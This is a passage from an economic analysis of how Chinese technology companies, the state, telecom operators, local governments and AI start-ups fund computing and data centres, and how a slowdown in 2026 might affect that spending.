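Tencent's numbers do not fit the simple identity exactly because the company also subtracts payments for media content and leases, and because it counts capex when equipment arrives but usually pays suppliers about 60 days later, as Tiger Brokers' *Tencent Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* (2025) explains. So it paid 65.1 billion yuan for capex in the quarter, less than the 81.4 billion it reported.

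A much larger item, Tencent's prepayments for computing, is counted in operating cash flow. Without them, its free cash flow would have been +16.9 billion yuan, so they must have come to 86 billion. Including capex, Tencent paid out about 151 billion yuan in three months, mostly for computing, while its operations brought in about 89 billion before the prepayments. Tencent may have bought some of this computing early, before components became more expensive or US rules tightened, in which case its cash flow will look better in the next few quarters.

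Higher component prices also mean that growth in capex overstates how much computing the companies are adding. Alibaba attributed its 60 per cent increase partly to rising chip component prices, along with faster expansion, additional ordinary processors for AI agents and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). If equipment prices had risen by a quarter, for example, 60 per cent more money would buy only 28 per cent more equipment.

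### Why reports of ByteDance's spending conflict

ByteDance planned capital expenditure of more than 200 billion yuan for 2026, up from a preliminary AI plan of 160 billion, according to a May 2026 report (Feng, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times (*TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, 2026) said the company was discussing up to US$70 billion, and one of Bloomberg's sources put the range at 400 to 500 billion yuan.

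Both reports may be accurate, since "more than 200 billion" is a minimum and "as much as US$70 billion" is a maximum. The higher figure also seems to be more recent, and Bloomberg's sources said it was preliminary and could change at least every quarter. City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* gives a third version, from November, of up to US$70 billion over three years. That may cover only the effort to catch up with American language models, or it may be the one-year figure misreported.

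ByteDance's borrowing gives a rough indication of its capex. Its net profit in the first half of 2026 was US$20 billion, slightly lower than a year before, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate, a year's profit would comfortably pay for capex of 200 billion yuan (about US$30 billion), but not 400 to 500 billion yuan. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reports that ByteDance recently took a bank loan of about US$30 billion, its largest ever. The company may have borrowed for other reasons, but the loan makes more sense if its actual capex is well above 200 billion yuan.

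### What a 5 per cent fall in revenue would do

If a recession cut Tencent's quarterly revenue of 207.3 billion yuan by 5 per cent, the company would lose about 10 billion yuan, or one-eighth of the quarter's capex, before any savings on costs. Tencent keeps 56 per cent of its revenue after the direct costs of its services, so if those costs fell in proportion to revenue, the loss would be 5.8 billion yuan, or 7 per cent of capex. Some of these costs, such as payments to content makers, fall with revenue, but the cost of running servers mostly doesn't, so the true loss would be between the two figures.

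Tencent could have less money for data centres than it planned even if its revenue grows. If managers have budgeted for growth of 8 per cent and get 3 per cent, revenue will be almost 5 per cent below budget.

Tencent's cash position now depends much more on how much computing it decides to buy than on how much Chinese consumers spend. Its quarterly revenue would have to fall by more than 40 per cent, with no costs saved, to reduce its cash by as much as the prepayments for computing did in one quarter. An ordinary slowdown would reduce revenue by much less.

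Alibaba has less room to absorb a fall in revenue. A 5 per cent drop would be 13.6 billion yuan, which is more than a quarter of its capex and most of the roughly 16 billion yuan that its operations brought in. Its costs would fall too, so it would lose less than that. But its e-commerce division, which earns more than the group as a whole because other divisions lose money, is also the division that depends most directly on Chinese consumers.

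### What can fill the gap, and for how long

Alibaba's cash and liquid investments fell from 573.9 billion yuan in September 2025 (Alibaba, 2025) to 474.5 billion in June 2026. *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026) puts the company's net cash, what would remain after repaying its debts, at US$32.9 billion, or about 220 billion yuan. That would last a little over six quarters, until spring 2028, at the third quarter's rate of outflow, but would run out by the end of 2027 at the second quarter's rate.

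Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, with the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to 饶. Alibaba's net cash would probably run out shortly before cash flow turns positive. The company would still hold as much in liquid assets as it owes, so it wouldn't be bankrupt. But it would have to borrow, sell shares or sell some of its investments in other companies, and a weak economy could make all of these harder.

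Tencent has more capacity to borrow, although its finances have weakened quickly. In September 2025 it had 102.4 billion yuan more cash than debt, and a year later it had 13.7 billion more debt than cash. Lenders often compare debt with EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Tencent's adjusted EBITDA was 265.9 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, or about 355 billion at an annual rate. If free cash flow stayed as bad as in the third quarter for two more years, net debt would reach about 570 billion yuan, not counting dividends and share buybacks. That would be 1.6 times annual EBITDA, a ratio most lenders would tolerate from a company with steady earnings.

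A slowdown may even help the strongest borrowers for a while. Credit growth in China is weak partly because few healthy companies want loans, so banks have reason to lend to ByteDance. Investors abroad also remain willing to buy AI companies' bonds. JPMorgan expects large AI companies worldwide to raise US$450 billion in investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from US$368 billion in 2026, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Chinese companies will have to compete with American ones for this money.

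Share sales raise less money. Alibaba sold new shares for HK$80 billion (about US$10 billion) in August 2026 and said it would spend all of the proceeds on AI, mainly on infrastructure. That amount covers about two quarters of the company's cash outflow at the latest rate. Alibaba's chip-design unit, T-Head, has also filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, which could bring in outside money without Alibaba issuing more of its own shares.

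Alibaba's shares have fallen about 40 per cent in 2026, which The Straits Times attributes to investors' worries about weak Chinese demand and rising spending on AI. After a fall of that size, a company has to issue two-thirds more shares to raise the same amount, diluting existing shareholders more. Tencent's shares were about 37 per cent below their high just before its results, according to *Tencent-Aktie* (2026). ByteDance is unlisted, but Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026) gives a lower valuation than the US$550 billion of an earlier stake sale. ByteDance is buying back shares, so it does not seem short of cash yet.

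Income from abroad protects ByteDance more than it protects other Chinese technology companies. More than 30 per cent of ByteDance's revenue came from overseas in the first half of 2026, up from about 25 per cent in 2024. If Chinese revenue makes up 70 per cent of the total and falls by 10 per cent, 20 per cent growth overseas would limit the fall in total revenue to 1 per cent. But foreign income has its own risks. Tencent's revenue from games abroad fell 9 per cent in the third quarter, mainly because it had been unusually high a year earlier.

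Cloud customers also help by paying in advance. Alibaba reported that higher prepayments reduced its cash outflow, and Baidu reported more prepayments and longer contracts. Prepayments can cover a gap of several months but not several years, because they bring cash forward without adding to the total. The cloud company must deliver the computing later, when those customers will pay it less, and it will have trouble replacing them if they are start-ups whose investors have stopped funding them.

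### How far AI pays for itself

The cloud businesses are growing much faster than the economy. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 per cent to 61 billion yuan in the third quarter, and the division's adjusted profit more than doubled to 8.8 billion yuan. Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35 per cent. At Baidu, revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94 per cent to 8.2 billion yuan, and the part from renting out AI chips almost tripled.

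Some of this demand comes from companies that train AI models, and these companies depend on investors themselves. But 饶 reports that Alibaba's growth also came from car makers, financial firms, biotechnology and other industries. These customers may keep buying AI in a slowdown if it lowers their wage costs. However, a car maker whose sales are falling may also cut its whole technology budget. We can't tell which effect is stronger from a few years of fast growth from a low base.

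Wu expects Alibaba to recover what it invests in AI computing within three years. Alibaba spent about 118 billion yuan on capex between April and September 2026. If all of it went into computing, those purchases would have to return about 39 billion a year in cash. Alibaba's AI products currently bring in about 72 billion yuan a year, before costs, but earlier servers already produce that revenue, so the new ones have to bring in new business. AI revenue has more than doubled each year for over three years, and if it doubles again, Wu's target is plausible. If growth falls to 30 per cent, revenue would rise by only about 22 billion, and the target would look much too optimistic unless Alibaba could use the computing profitably in its own services.

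Consumers pay for very little of this. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 300 million monthly users, and the company is preparing to charge for subscriptions in a country where people dislike paying for online services. Alibaba's model laboratory and applications, including its Qwen chatbot, had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter and lost 10.5 billion. Alibaba attributes the loss to higher investment in AI and the rising cost of inference. In the second quarter, the loss was 13.9 billion.

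Popular AI products can reduce a company's profit. Tencent's work assistant, WorkBuddy, has more than 10 million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens a day. The company's operating profit, excluding share-based pay and some other items, fell 6 per cent in the third quarter. Without its new AI products, it would have risen 8 per cent to 83.3 billion yuan, so these products reduced profit by about 15 billion yuan in three months. Tencent could charge more or limit free use, but households worried about their jobs are unlikely to take out new subscriptions, and rivals still offer their products free.

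### Has AI spending escaped the slowdown, or only delayed its response?

Managers at these companies now give AI priority over other projects. Tencent's leadership has called the change to AI a matter of survival, according to 世界新聞網. Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research, told Bloomberg that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba now see AI infrastructure as "a strategic asset rather than a discretionary line item". 經濟通's *傳張一鳴揚言字節AI最快2029年追平OpenAI與Anthropic* (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, does not expect to match the leading American laboratories before 2029 or 2030. With that timetable, he has little reason to stop building because of one bad year.

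Their budgets fit this view. In the third quarter, Tencent's general and administrative costs other than R&D rose only 2 per cent, while its R&D spending rose by about 40 per cent even though operating profit fell. In the third quarter of 2025, its capex fell 24 per cent, but it had plenty of cash, so a shortage of money clearly did not cause the fall. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that chip supply was limiting growth on the mainland.

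But these companies have not yet had to choose between AI and solvency, or even between AI and a good credit rating. Tencent (2026) said its "highly resilient and cash-generative core businesses" funded its investments, but in the third quarter of 2026 those businesses no longer covered the full amount, and savings or outside money had to make up the difference. In the French study, R&D spending became more procyclical as credit constraints tightened, and China's technology giants have only recently begun to need much outside finance. They may have been resilient so far simply because lenders have been willing to lend to them.

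Some of the plans already depend on the economy. ByteDance has discussed raising capex to about US$100 billion in 2027, but only if economic and business conditions are favourable, according to Bloomberg's sources. Alibaba's finance chief promises "disciplined investments" and a return to positive free cash flow. Wu has said that Alibaba may lower its long-term computing targets, although he blames changes in export rules rather than weaker consumer spending.

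Baidu is the closest example of what happens when a company's older business shrinks. Its R&D spending fell 7 per cent while its advertising revenue fell by more than a fifth. With 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments, it could have kept R&D spending level. Baidu is only one company, and R&D is not the same as buying chips, but its managers did not protect all its AI-related spending.

Accounting also delays the effect of this spending on profit, because a company records a server's cost gradually, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use it. If Tencent's 166 billion yuan of capex in the first nine months of 2026 went entirely into equipment that lasts five years, it would reduce profit by about 8 billion yuan every quarter until 2031, even if Tencent bought nothing more. Its quarterly depreciation on property and equipment has already risen from 7.3 to 12 billion yuan in a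 year. Investors who accept today's profits may be less patient in 2027, when more of this cost appears.

The evidence suggests that the companies would keep building through a long stagnation, at least through 2027. Tencent and ByteDance could probably also get through an ordinary recession without deep cuts. Alibaba would be more likely to postpone orders, since it has little operating cash and its shares have already fallen a long way. In a financial crisis, even Tencent would have to slow down within a quarter or two, because it now spends far more than it earns. It would probably cut new orders first, and would still get the computing it had already paid for, as long as its suppliers could deliver.

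## Does the Chinese state spend more or less on computing when growth falls?

If a downturn forced technology companies to cut their orders, the Chinese state could in principle take over some of the spending. Some argue that it would not, because a government in a recession wants to create jobs and get households to spend more. A data centre does little for either, since it employs few people once it is running. China's governments also have large debts, which limit their spending. On this view, they would favour bridges, dams and power stations, and a large state project to build advanced AI might start some years late. A common reply is that AI costs so little relative to China's economy that only political will matters.

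Beijing kept computing a priority in 2026, making it part of its main infrastructure programme even as the state spent less on farming, the environment and much else. But the state pays for only a small part of China's AI, its money has been slow to reach building sites, and local governments have lost much of their income.

### The Six Networks

The programme covers water, power grids, computing, communications, underground pipes and logistics. Its official purpose is to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, according to Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026). The leadership adopted it in April 2026, just after a quarter of 5 per cent growth, so the slowdown that followed cannot have caused it, although domestic demand had already been weak for years.

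Supporters of the programme answer the point about jobs by noting that Chinese factories make most of the servers, optical parts, cables and electrical machinery that a data centre needs. Zhongji Xuchuang, which makes the optical modules that link servers, almost tripled its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Spending on imported chips raises Chinese output much less, so a rule that favours Chinese chips also makes the programme a better stimulus.

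The Straits Times' *Six Networks* reports that China Securities, a broker, expects the whole programme to cost more than 26 trillion yuan by 2030, nearly 50 per cent more than China invested in the same fields in the previous five years. Computing accounts for 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), which quotes Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency.

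This figure is a forecast, not a state budget. In the Chinese wording, published in National Business Daily's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), Jiang attributes it to "relevant institutions" and adds that companies do most of the investing in computing. He describes the state's task as planning and making sure that investors get the inputs they need. *發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍* (黃, 2026) reports that another NDRC official had said in June that market forces would play the decisive role.

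Four trillion yuan over five years is 0.8 trillion a year, a little over half a per cent of China's 2026 GDP, which will be between 145 and 150 trillion yuan. The government could protect spending of that size in a bad year, but it is too small to offset a broad slowdown. Fixed-asset investment averaged about 48 trillion yuan a year from 2021 to 2025. An 8 per cent fall from that level would remove almost 4 trillion in a single year, about five times what computing would add.

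Companies may reach the forecast without much state help. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to make about US$100 billion (about 670 billion yuan) in capital investments in 2026, according to UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). Some of that money goes abroad or to non-computing uses, but these four companies alone come fairly close to the yearly average.

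### Two trillion or four?

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on AI data centres over five years. According to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, which would form a single network by 2028. The money would come largely from government debt and state funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The total excludes Alibaba's and Tencent's own spending. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage and could change.

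Trivium China objected in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that the number was old. In January 2025, officials presenting guidelines on national data infrastructure had already projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years.

The figures of 2 and 4 trillion are consistent if the smaller one covers a state-led network and the larger one adds what companies build for themselves. The state-led part would then be about 0.4 trillion a year, or less than 0.3 per cent of GDP. But the January 2025 projection was for total investment, which presumably included companies. If Bloomberg's number comes from that projection, we can't subtract one figure from the other to find the state's share.

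When judging the effect of a slowdown, the date officials settled on the 2 trillion figure matters more than its size. If Trivium is right, they chose it when the economy was officially growing at about 5 per cent, and did not raise or lower it when growth weakened. Such long-term plans probably shield computing from one or two bad years, but they are weak evidence that the state would spend more in a recession.

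### Bonds, policy banks and telecom operators

The central government pays for favoured projects partly by selling ultra-long special treasury bonds, which it does not have to repay for decades. It planned to sell 1 trillion yuan of these bonds in 2026 and invest 755 billion yuan from the central budget. It expected to hand out most of both by the end of June. One batch of 216.8 billion yuan went to 336 projects. The announcements do not give computing's share.

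The policy banks provide seed capital. Suppose a data centre costs 10 billion yuan and lenders want its owner to put in 2 billion first. An owner with only 1.3 billion cannot start. If a policy bank supplies the missing 0.7 billion, the owner can borrow the other 8 billion from ordinary banks.

Three policy banks paid out 800 billion yuan in this way in September and October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues 800 bln yuan via financial instruments to expand investment* (2026). This seed capital covers 7 per cent of the projects' planned total cost of about 11.6 trillion yuan. The total is a poor measure of new spending, since some of the projects would have gone ahead anyway.

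Xinhua writes that a large share went to AI and the digital economy, but the banks report AI together with other fields. The China Development Bank's figure of 179 billion covers AI, green development, biomedicine and consumption, and the Agricultural Development Bank's figure of nearly 200 billion includes drones and light aircraft. The Export-Import Bank's figure of a little under 60 billion brings the total for these categories to about 440 billion. Computing may have received much less than that.

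The programme grew from 500 billion yuan in 2025 to 800 billion in 2026 while the economy slowed. But the government set the 2026 figure in its annual work report in March, before growth fell, so the slowdown can have affected only the programme's timing.

The Chinese state buys servers through its telecom operators. The table shows their capital spending plans in billions of yuan, from 經濟通, Sing Tao Headline's *中电信去年纯利升0.5% 料今年资本开支将按年下降9.2%* (2026) and RCR Wireless' *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending* (2026). The profit figures come from The Standard's *China Mobile profit down 7.9pc for first three quarters*, China Telecom's *中国电信股份有限公司2026年第三季度报告* (2026) and The Standard's *China Unicom's profit drops 33.6pc for first three quarters* (2026).

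| Operator | Planned capex, 2026 | Of which computing | Net profit, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 136.6 (−9.5%) | about 50 (+62%) | 106.2 (−7.9%) |
| China Telecom | about 73 (−9.2%) | 25.5 (+26%) | 26.2 (−14.8%) |
| China Unicom | about 50 (−8%) | more than 17.5 | 13.3 (−33.6%) |

China Mobile's 50 billion is an estimate from a share of "over 37 per cent", which may include some network equipment.

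China's three state-owned telecom operators are all spending less in total and moving money from phone networks to computing. Together they planned to invest about 26 billion yuan less than in 2025. The shift to computing is good for AI, but the cut in total spending reduces demand in the economy, which is the opposite of stimulus.

The state is partly responsible for the telecom companies' lower profits. In January 2026 it raised value-added tax on some telecom services from 6 to 9 per cent, even though it relies on these companies to build its computing network. They can still afford to build it. China Telecom's operations brought in 97.7 billion yuan in nine months, 12 per cent more than a year earlier and well above its capex budget for the whole year. It also paid an interim dividend of about 14.7 billion yuan, more than half its annual computing budget. In a recession, the state could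 ask the companies to pay smaller dividends and buy more servers.

But the operators spend too little on computing to replace the technology companies' spending. They plan to spend somewhat more than 90 billion yuan on it in 2026. If the four big technology companies cut their 670 billion yuan by a fifth, the operators would have to more than double their computing budgets to make up the difference.

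### Why the money had not reached building sites by October

Infrastructure investment was 12.2 per cent lower in October 2026 than a year earlier, after a fall of 5.6 per cent in September, according to Trivium's newsletter for Sinica Podcast. Investment fell even though the policy banks had just paid out their 800 billion yuan and the central bank had told them to lend more to Six Networks projects. Investment was already very weak in the second half of 2025, which should have made the year-on-year fall smaller. In September, Sinica Podcast had published Trivium's forecast that infrastructure investment would grow again.

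Part of the explanation is that building takes time. The banks finished paying out on 28 October. After that, a project's owner still has to borrow the rest, sign contracts and order equipment, and work appears in the statistics only once it is done.

Much of the money that governments raised through heavy bond sales also stayed unspent in the bank accounts of the finance ministry and local finance departments. These fiscal deposits rose by 1.4 trillion yuan in October, nearly double the increase a year earlier. They do not show what happened to the policy banks' money, which goes to project companies. But the two delays may be connected, because a project with seed capital from a policy bank may still be waiting for its city's share of the funding. The kinds of project that depend most on local government money did worst in October.

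The broad government budget ran a surplus of 265.7 billion yuan that month, according to The Business Times' *China’s offshore tax clampdown pushes budget into rare surplus*. Spending rose 4.7 per cent, its first increase in eight months, but a campaign against untaxed offshore wealth brought in more than 120 billion yuan at once. Because the government took in more than it spent, it was not adding to demand overall.

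Goldman Sachs' economists suggest that officials also had a reason to save some of the money for early 2027, since growth for 2026 was almost certain to meet the target and the money could help meet the next one. But on 21 November the NDRC told local authorities to build and pay out faster, according to Bloomberg's *China’s top planner seeks faster construction of state projects* (2026).

If Goldman is right, stimulus depends more on the gap between growth and the target than on growth itself. In a long stagnation, Beijing could lower the target a little each year and never spend much more. A recession would push growth far below any likely target, leaving Beijing no reason to hold money back. Beijing would then probably release the deposits and borrow more, and computing would get a share. But the money would still be slow to arrive. The government announced its seed capital in March, the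 banks did not pay it out until September and October, and investment was still falling in October. A developer that loses its funding in a recession could run out of money long before this help arrived.

### Science, pensions and banks compete for the same money

The regular budget shows priorities more clearly, because the finance ministry publishes it by purpose. The figures below cover all levels of government from January to September 2026, in billions of yuan. They come from etnet's *內地首三季財收同比增5.1%、支出增1%* (2026), and the last column is calculated from the first two.

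| Purpose | Spending | Change on a year earlier | Change in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 731.7 | +3.0% | +21 |
| Social security and employment | 3,673.2 | +5.2% | +182 |
| Health | 1,691.6 | +7.7% | +121 |
| Interest on debt | 1,027.9 | +4.7% | +46 |
| Farming, forestry and water | 1,525.7 | −5.1% | −82 |
| Environment | 343.5 | −12.5% | −49 |
| Total, including other purposes | 21,019.9 | +1.0% | +208 |

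Science spending grew faster than the budget as a whole, but its growth has slowed. It rose 5.7 per cent in the first ten months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's fiscal revenue up 0.8 pct in first 10 months* (2025). So the state protected science from cuts but did not use it as stimulus, as one would expect of a government that thinks of research spending as a share of GDP. The central government has more room to spend than the cities, and its total spending rose 5.8 per cent, against 0.2 per cent for local governments. The science budget is only a rough guide to AI spending, because it covers every field from farming to space and leaves out data centres that the state funds through bonds.

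Social security and health together received about 300 billion yuan more in this budget than a year before, 14 times the increase for science. Many economists want Beijing to do more for households. In February 2026, the International Monetary Fund called for stronger social protection so that families would feel less need to save as a precaution, according to Arab48's *الصين توسّع تحرّكاتها لدعم اقتصادها قبل نهاية العام* (2026). The economist Zhao Jian calls China's reliance on debt-funded investment "an opiate draining economic vitality" and wants the central government to support households instead, according to Sinification's *Economic Digest October 2026* (2026).

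Banks and insurers also need state money. The finance ministry is issuing 300 billion yuan of special bonds to strengthen eight state banks and insurers, according to NDTV Profit's *China Pumps $45 Billion Into Banks, Insurers To Shore Up Economy*. That amount would cover more than three years of the telecom operators' computing budgets at the 2026 rate. The bonds may still help AI indirectly, since stronger banks can lend more.

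If the whole 0.8 trillion yuan a year for computing were shared among China's 1.4 billion people, each would get about 570 yuan (US$85). Most of that money belongs to companies, so the state cannot simply hand it out. A programme large enough to change how families spend would need money from the rest of the Six Networks or new borrowing. The argument that a recession pits AI against households is therefore right about the budget in general, but computing is too small a part of it to be the obvious thing to cut.

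Worries about jobs may affect the use of AI more than the building of data centres. On 23 October, the State Council told local governments to introduce AI more slowly and cautiously in industries that employ many people. If unemployment rose, such advice could become stricter, and companies would buy less AI.

### Local governments have lost their land money

Cities and counties earned 1.61 trillion yuan from land sales in the first nine months of 2026, down 27.9 per cent, or about 620 billion yuan, from a year earlier. Land income is now less than half its 2021 peak.

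Local governments have borrowed to cover the shortfall. They owed 61 trillion yuan at the end of October, according to QNA's *China Issues $687 Billion in New Local Government Bonds in 10 Months* (2026), and that official total excludes what they owe through companies. More than half of the 9.47 trillion yuan in bonds they sold in ten months only replaced older bonds. Beijing is also trying to stop hidden borrowing, which used to pay for many local projects.

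Local budgets are tight, as a support measure from October 2026 shows. Beijing released 550 billion yuan of unused borrowing rights to local governments, but set aside 300 billion for the daily running of counties and districts. Only the remaining 250 billion was for infrastructure, mainly in richer areas and for projects already under way.

Yet the property slump was also one reason why local governments started building AI data centres. Zuhair's *Has the AI Data Center “Bubble” Popped in China?* cites an MIT Technology Review report that local leaders saw AI infrastructure as a new form of stimulus after the property market weakened. A city that can't sell its land gives up little by offering it to a data centre. In this respect, local support for computing increased as growth fell, at least at first.

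The building rush of 2023 and 2024 was broad. Even a county in Shandong planned a computing centre for 1.5 billion yuan. But no count of the projects is reliable. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites Caijing, a Chinese magazine, which found at least 30 local tenders worth 27.5 billion yuan between January and mid-October 2024. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) gives 458 tenders for 2024, possibly because it includes smaller contracts. By June 2026, China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction.

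赛格大道 blames the way the state judges its officials, who get credit for the money invested, the number of server racks and the rated speed of the chips. Companies that rent computing care instead about the hourly price of a chip and whether the system works, so an official can succeed with a centre that has hardly any customers.

### Subsidies for building, using and powering chips

Local governments help data centres in several ways, including building subsidies, which pay the owner whether or not anybody uses the chips. 科技四少 (2026) argues in *警惕算力泡沫* that these subsidies attracted investors who knew nothing about the industry.

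A computing voucher pays part of a customer's bill. If a start-up rents computing for 1 million yuan and its voucher covers 30 per cent, the start-up pays 700,000 yuan. Vouchers subsidise only computing that customers use, so they should waste less money, and they would help start-ups directly in a slump. But if a city accepts them only at its own centres, they may just bring customers to chips that nobody would otherwise choose. Vouchers also come out of the same shrinking local budgets.

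Electricity discounts save little compared with the cost of building a data centre. China Mobile is building a centre in Taizhou for 1 billion yuan, with room for over 1,000 servers. If each server and its cooling used 10 kilowatts all year, 1,000 of them would need about 88 million kilowatt-hours. A discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save less than 9 million yuan a year, under 1 per cent of the cost of building the centre. Discounts matter more for Chinese chips, which Goldman Sachs says do only 10 to 30 per cent as much computing per unit of power as imported ones.

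Inner Mongolia offers wind and solar power at about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The region's advantage comes from its geography and would last through a recession. Special local prices for heavy users are less secure, because a central plan for greener data centres calls for abolishing them.

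Beijing has tried to stop the worst waste. In 2024, the NDRC stopped approving energy use for most new data centres outside eight designated hubs. Some cities now write stricter contracts. Dezhou, in Shandong, required the builder of a 200-million-yuan centre to run it for at least five years and earn a minimum income from it. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains that the plan for 2026 to 2030 gives central planners more say over where centres go. The nearly 400 further projects suggest these rules have not ended the rush, though the planners may cancel some of those projects.

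### How much of the computing is idle?

Many articles state that most of China's AI computing stands idle, and some put the share at 80 per cent. That number mixes ordinary data centres with AI centres, according to 凤凰网, which lists five different things that people mean by utilisation:

- how many racks contain equipment
- how much of the equipment is switched on
- how hard the chips work while they run
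- how much of a training run is useful work and not waiting or repairs
- how much of the computing earns money

Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud estimates that chips in Chinese AI centres have work for half of their capacity and run at 60 per cent of their rated efficiency, and he multiplies the two to get 30 per cent. Only the first factor measures idleness in the usual sense. No computing centre reaches the rated speed of its chips for long, so even a fully used centre would score well below 100 per cent on this measure.

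The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent. But 434,000 chips running all year would supply that many hours, and Caijing cautiously estimated that China added a million AI chips in 2024 alone. The academy's figure must therefore exclude most of China's chips, probably including those that big companies run for themselves.

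Alibaba's chief executive says that hardly a single card in its cloud is idle. China Telecom, which is state-owned, uses 94 per cent of its own AI computing (张, 2026, *中国电信2026年半年报*), so state ownership does not by itself leave chips idle. The idle chips are mostly in smaller centres that local governments promoted. In one centre in western China with about 1,000 chips, fewer than half of the racks were full, the installed servers ran at under 30 per cent of capacity, and running costs were more than 30 million yuan a year.

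Growing demand has not filled these centres, as some people expected it to. In late 2024, Chinese experts thought the surplus might last until the middle of 2025. China's models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, but the measured utilisation of AI centres rose only from about a third in the first half of 2024 to 36.8 per cent in 2025. The two utilisation figures come from different sources, but such a small rise suggests that many of the idle centres are unsuitable, not just built ahead of demand. Others are waiting for chips, which are scarce.

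Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." The state hopes to fix this by linking centres into a national network that sends work to those with spare capacity. At the end of 2025, the national platform could direct only 110,000 of China's 1.59 million petaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed), or 7 per cent, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

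### What a yuan of stimulus buys

The usable computing that China gets from a yuan of state money is roughly the product of four things:

*usable compute* = *additional share* × *share spent on chips* × *compute per yuan of chips* × *utilisation*

The additional share is the part of the money that pays for something the owner would not have bought anyway. Suppose a telecom operator and a county spend the same share of state money on the same chips. The operator uses 94 per cent of its capacity, but half of the state's money replaces money it would have spent anyway, so each yuan adds 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47 units of computing. The county would have built nothing without help, but it uses only 30 per cent of its capacity, so each yuan adds 0.3 units. The operator therefore adds more computing per yuan, even though only half of the state's money is additional.

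How much computing a given sum buys can depend as much on the type of chip as on who owns the data centre. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese chips cost two to four times as much as imported ones for the same computing. A local government's centre that used Chinese chips at 30 per cent of capacity would then provide only 8 to 15 per cent of the computing that the same money would buy in imported chips at full use. Private companies that can't get imported chips face the same price difference, so it isn't the local government's fault.

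Small centres are even less useful for training frontier models than this suggests. The example run that takes 10,000 linked chips about 35 days would take 1,000 chips nearly a year. Ten 1,000-chip centres in different counties cannot easily share the work, because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud calls these scattered collections "fake 10,000-GPU clusters". The centres can still run finished models for users or train small ones, if their owners keep them working.

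China's total computing capacity is nevertheless growing very fast. It reached 2,592 exaFLOPS (thousands of petaFLOPS) at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座* (2026). The industry ministry plans a 6.2-fold rise over five years, which requires growth of only 44 per cent a year. China could therefore meet the target even if a recession cut the growth of computing by more than half. But the target measures rated speed, so idle chips count towards it as much as chips in use.

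In a recession, the state could get computing to model developers fastest by paying for time on clusters that already work well. The new five-year plan supports state purchases and leasing of computing. Where the good clusters are full, the state would have to outbid other customers, and local officials would have no new building to show for the money.

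## How do Chinese AI start-ups raise money in a weak economy?

A start-up that trains frontier models rents its computing with investors' money, because its revenue from customers does not cover its costs and it has no other business, such as online shopping or games, to make up the difference. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and MiniMax are the only listed Chinese companies that do little besides develop AI models. Neither makes a profit, and JPMorgan expects AI models and applications to become profitable only around 2028, according to Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*. Until then, such companies have to keep selling new shares to investors.

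The time a start-up can survive without new money is called its runway:

*runway* = *cash* / (*monthly spending* − *monthly revenue*)

Suppose a laboratory has 12 billion yuan in the bank, spends 1 billion a month and earns 200 million a month. Its money will last 15 months. If a recession cuts its revenue by a quarter, the money will last about 14 months. But if investors had put in only half as much, it would last seven and a half months. Weak consumer spending reduces Alibaba's cash directly, but it threatens a start-up mostly by making investors more cautious.

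A laboratory that is short of money can shrink its next training run, but its next model will then probably be worse, and investors will have less reason to fund the one after. Raising prices is also difficult. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory whose cheap, capable models unsettled the industry in early 2025, has made a 75 per cent discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports. Its Chinese rivals are cutting prices too.

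### Venture capital since the peak of 2021

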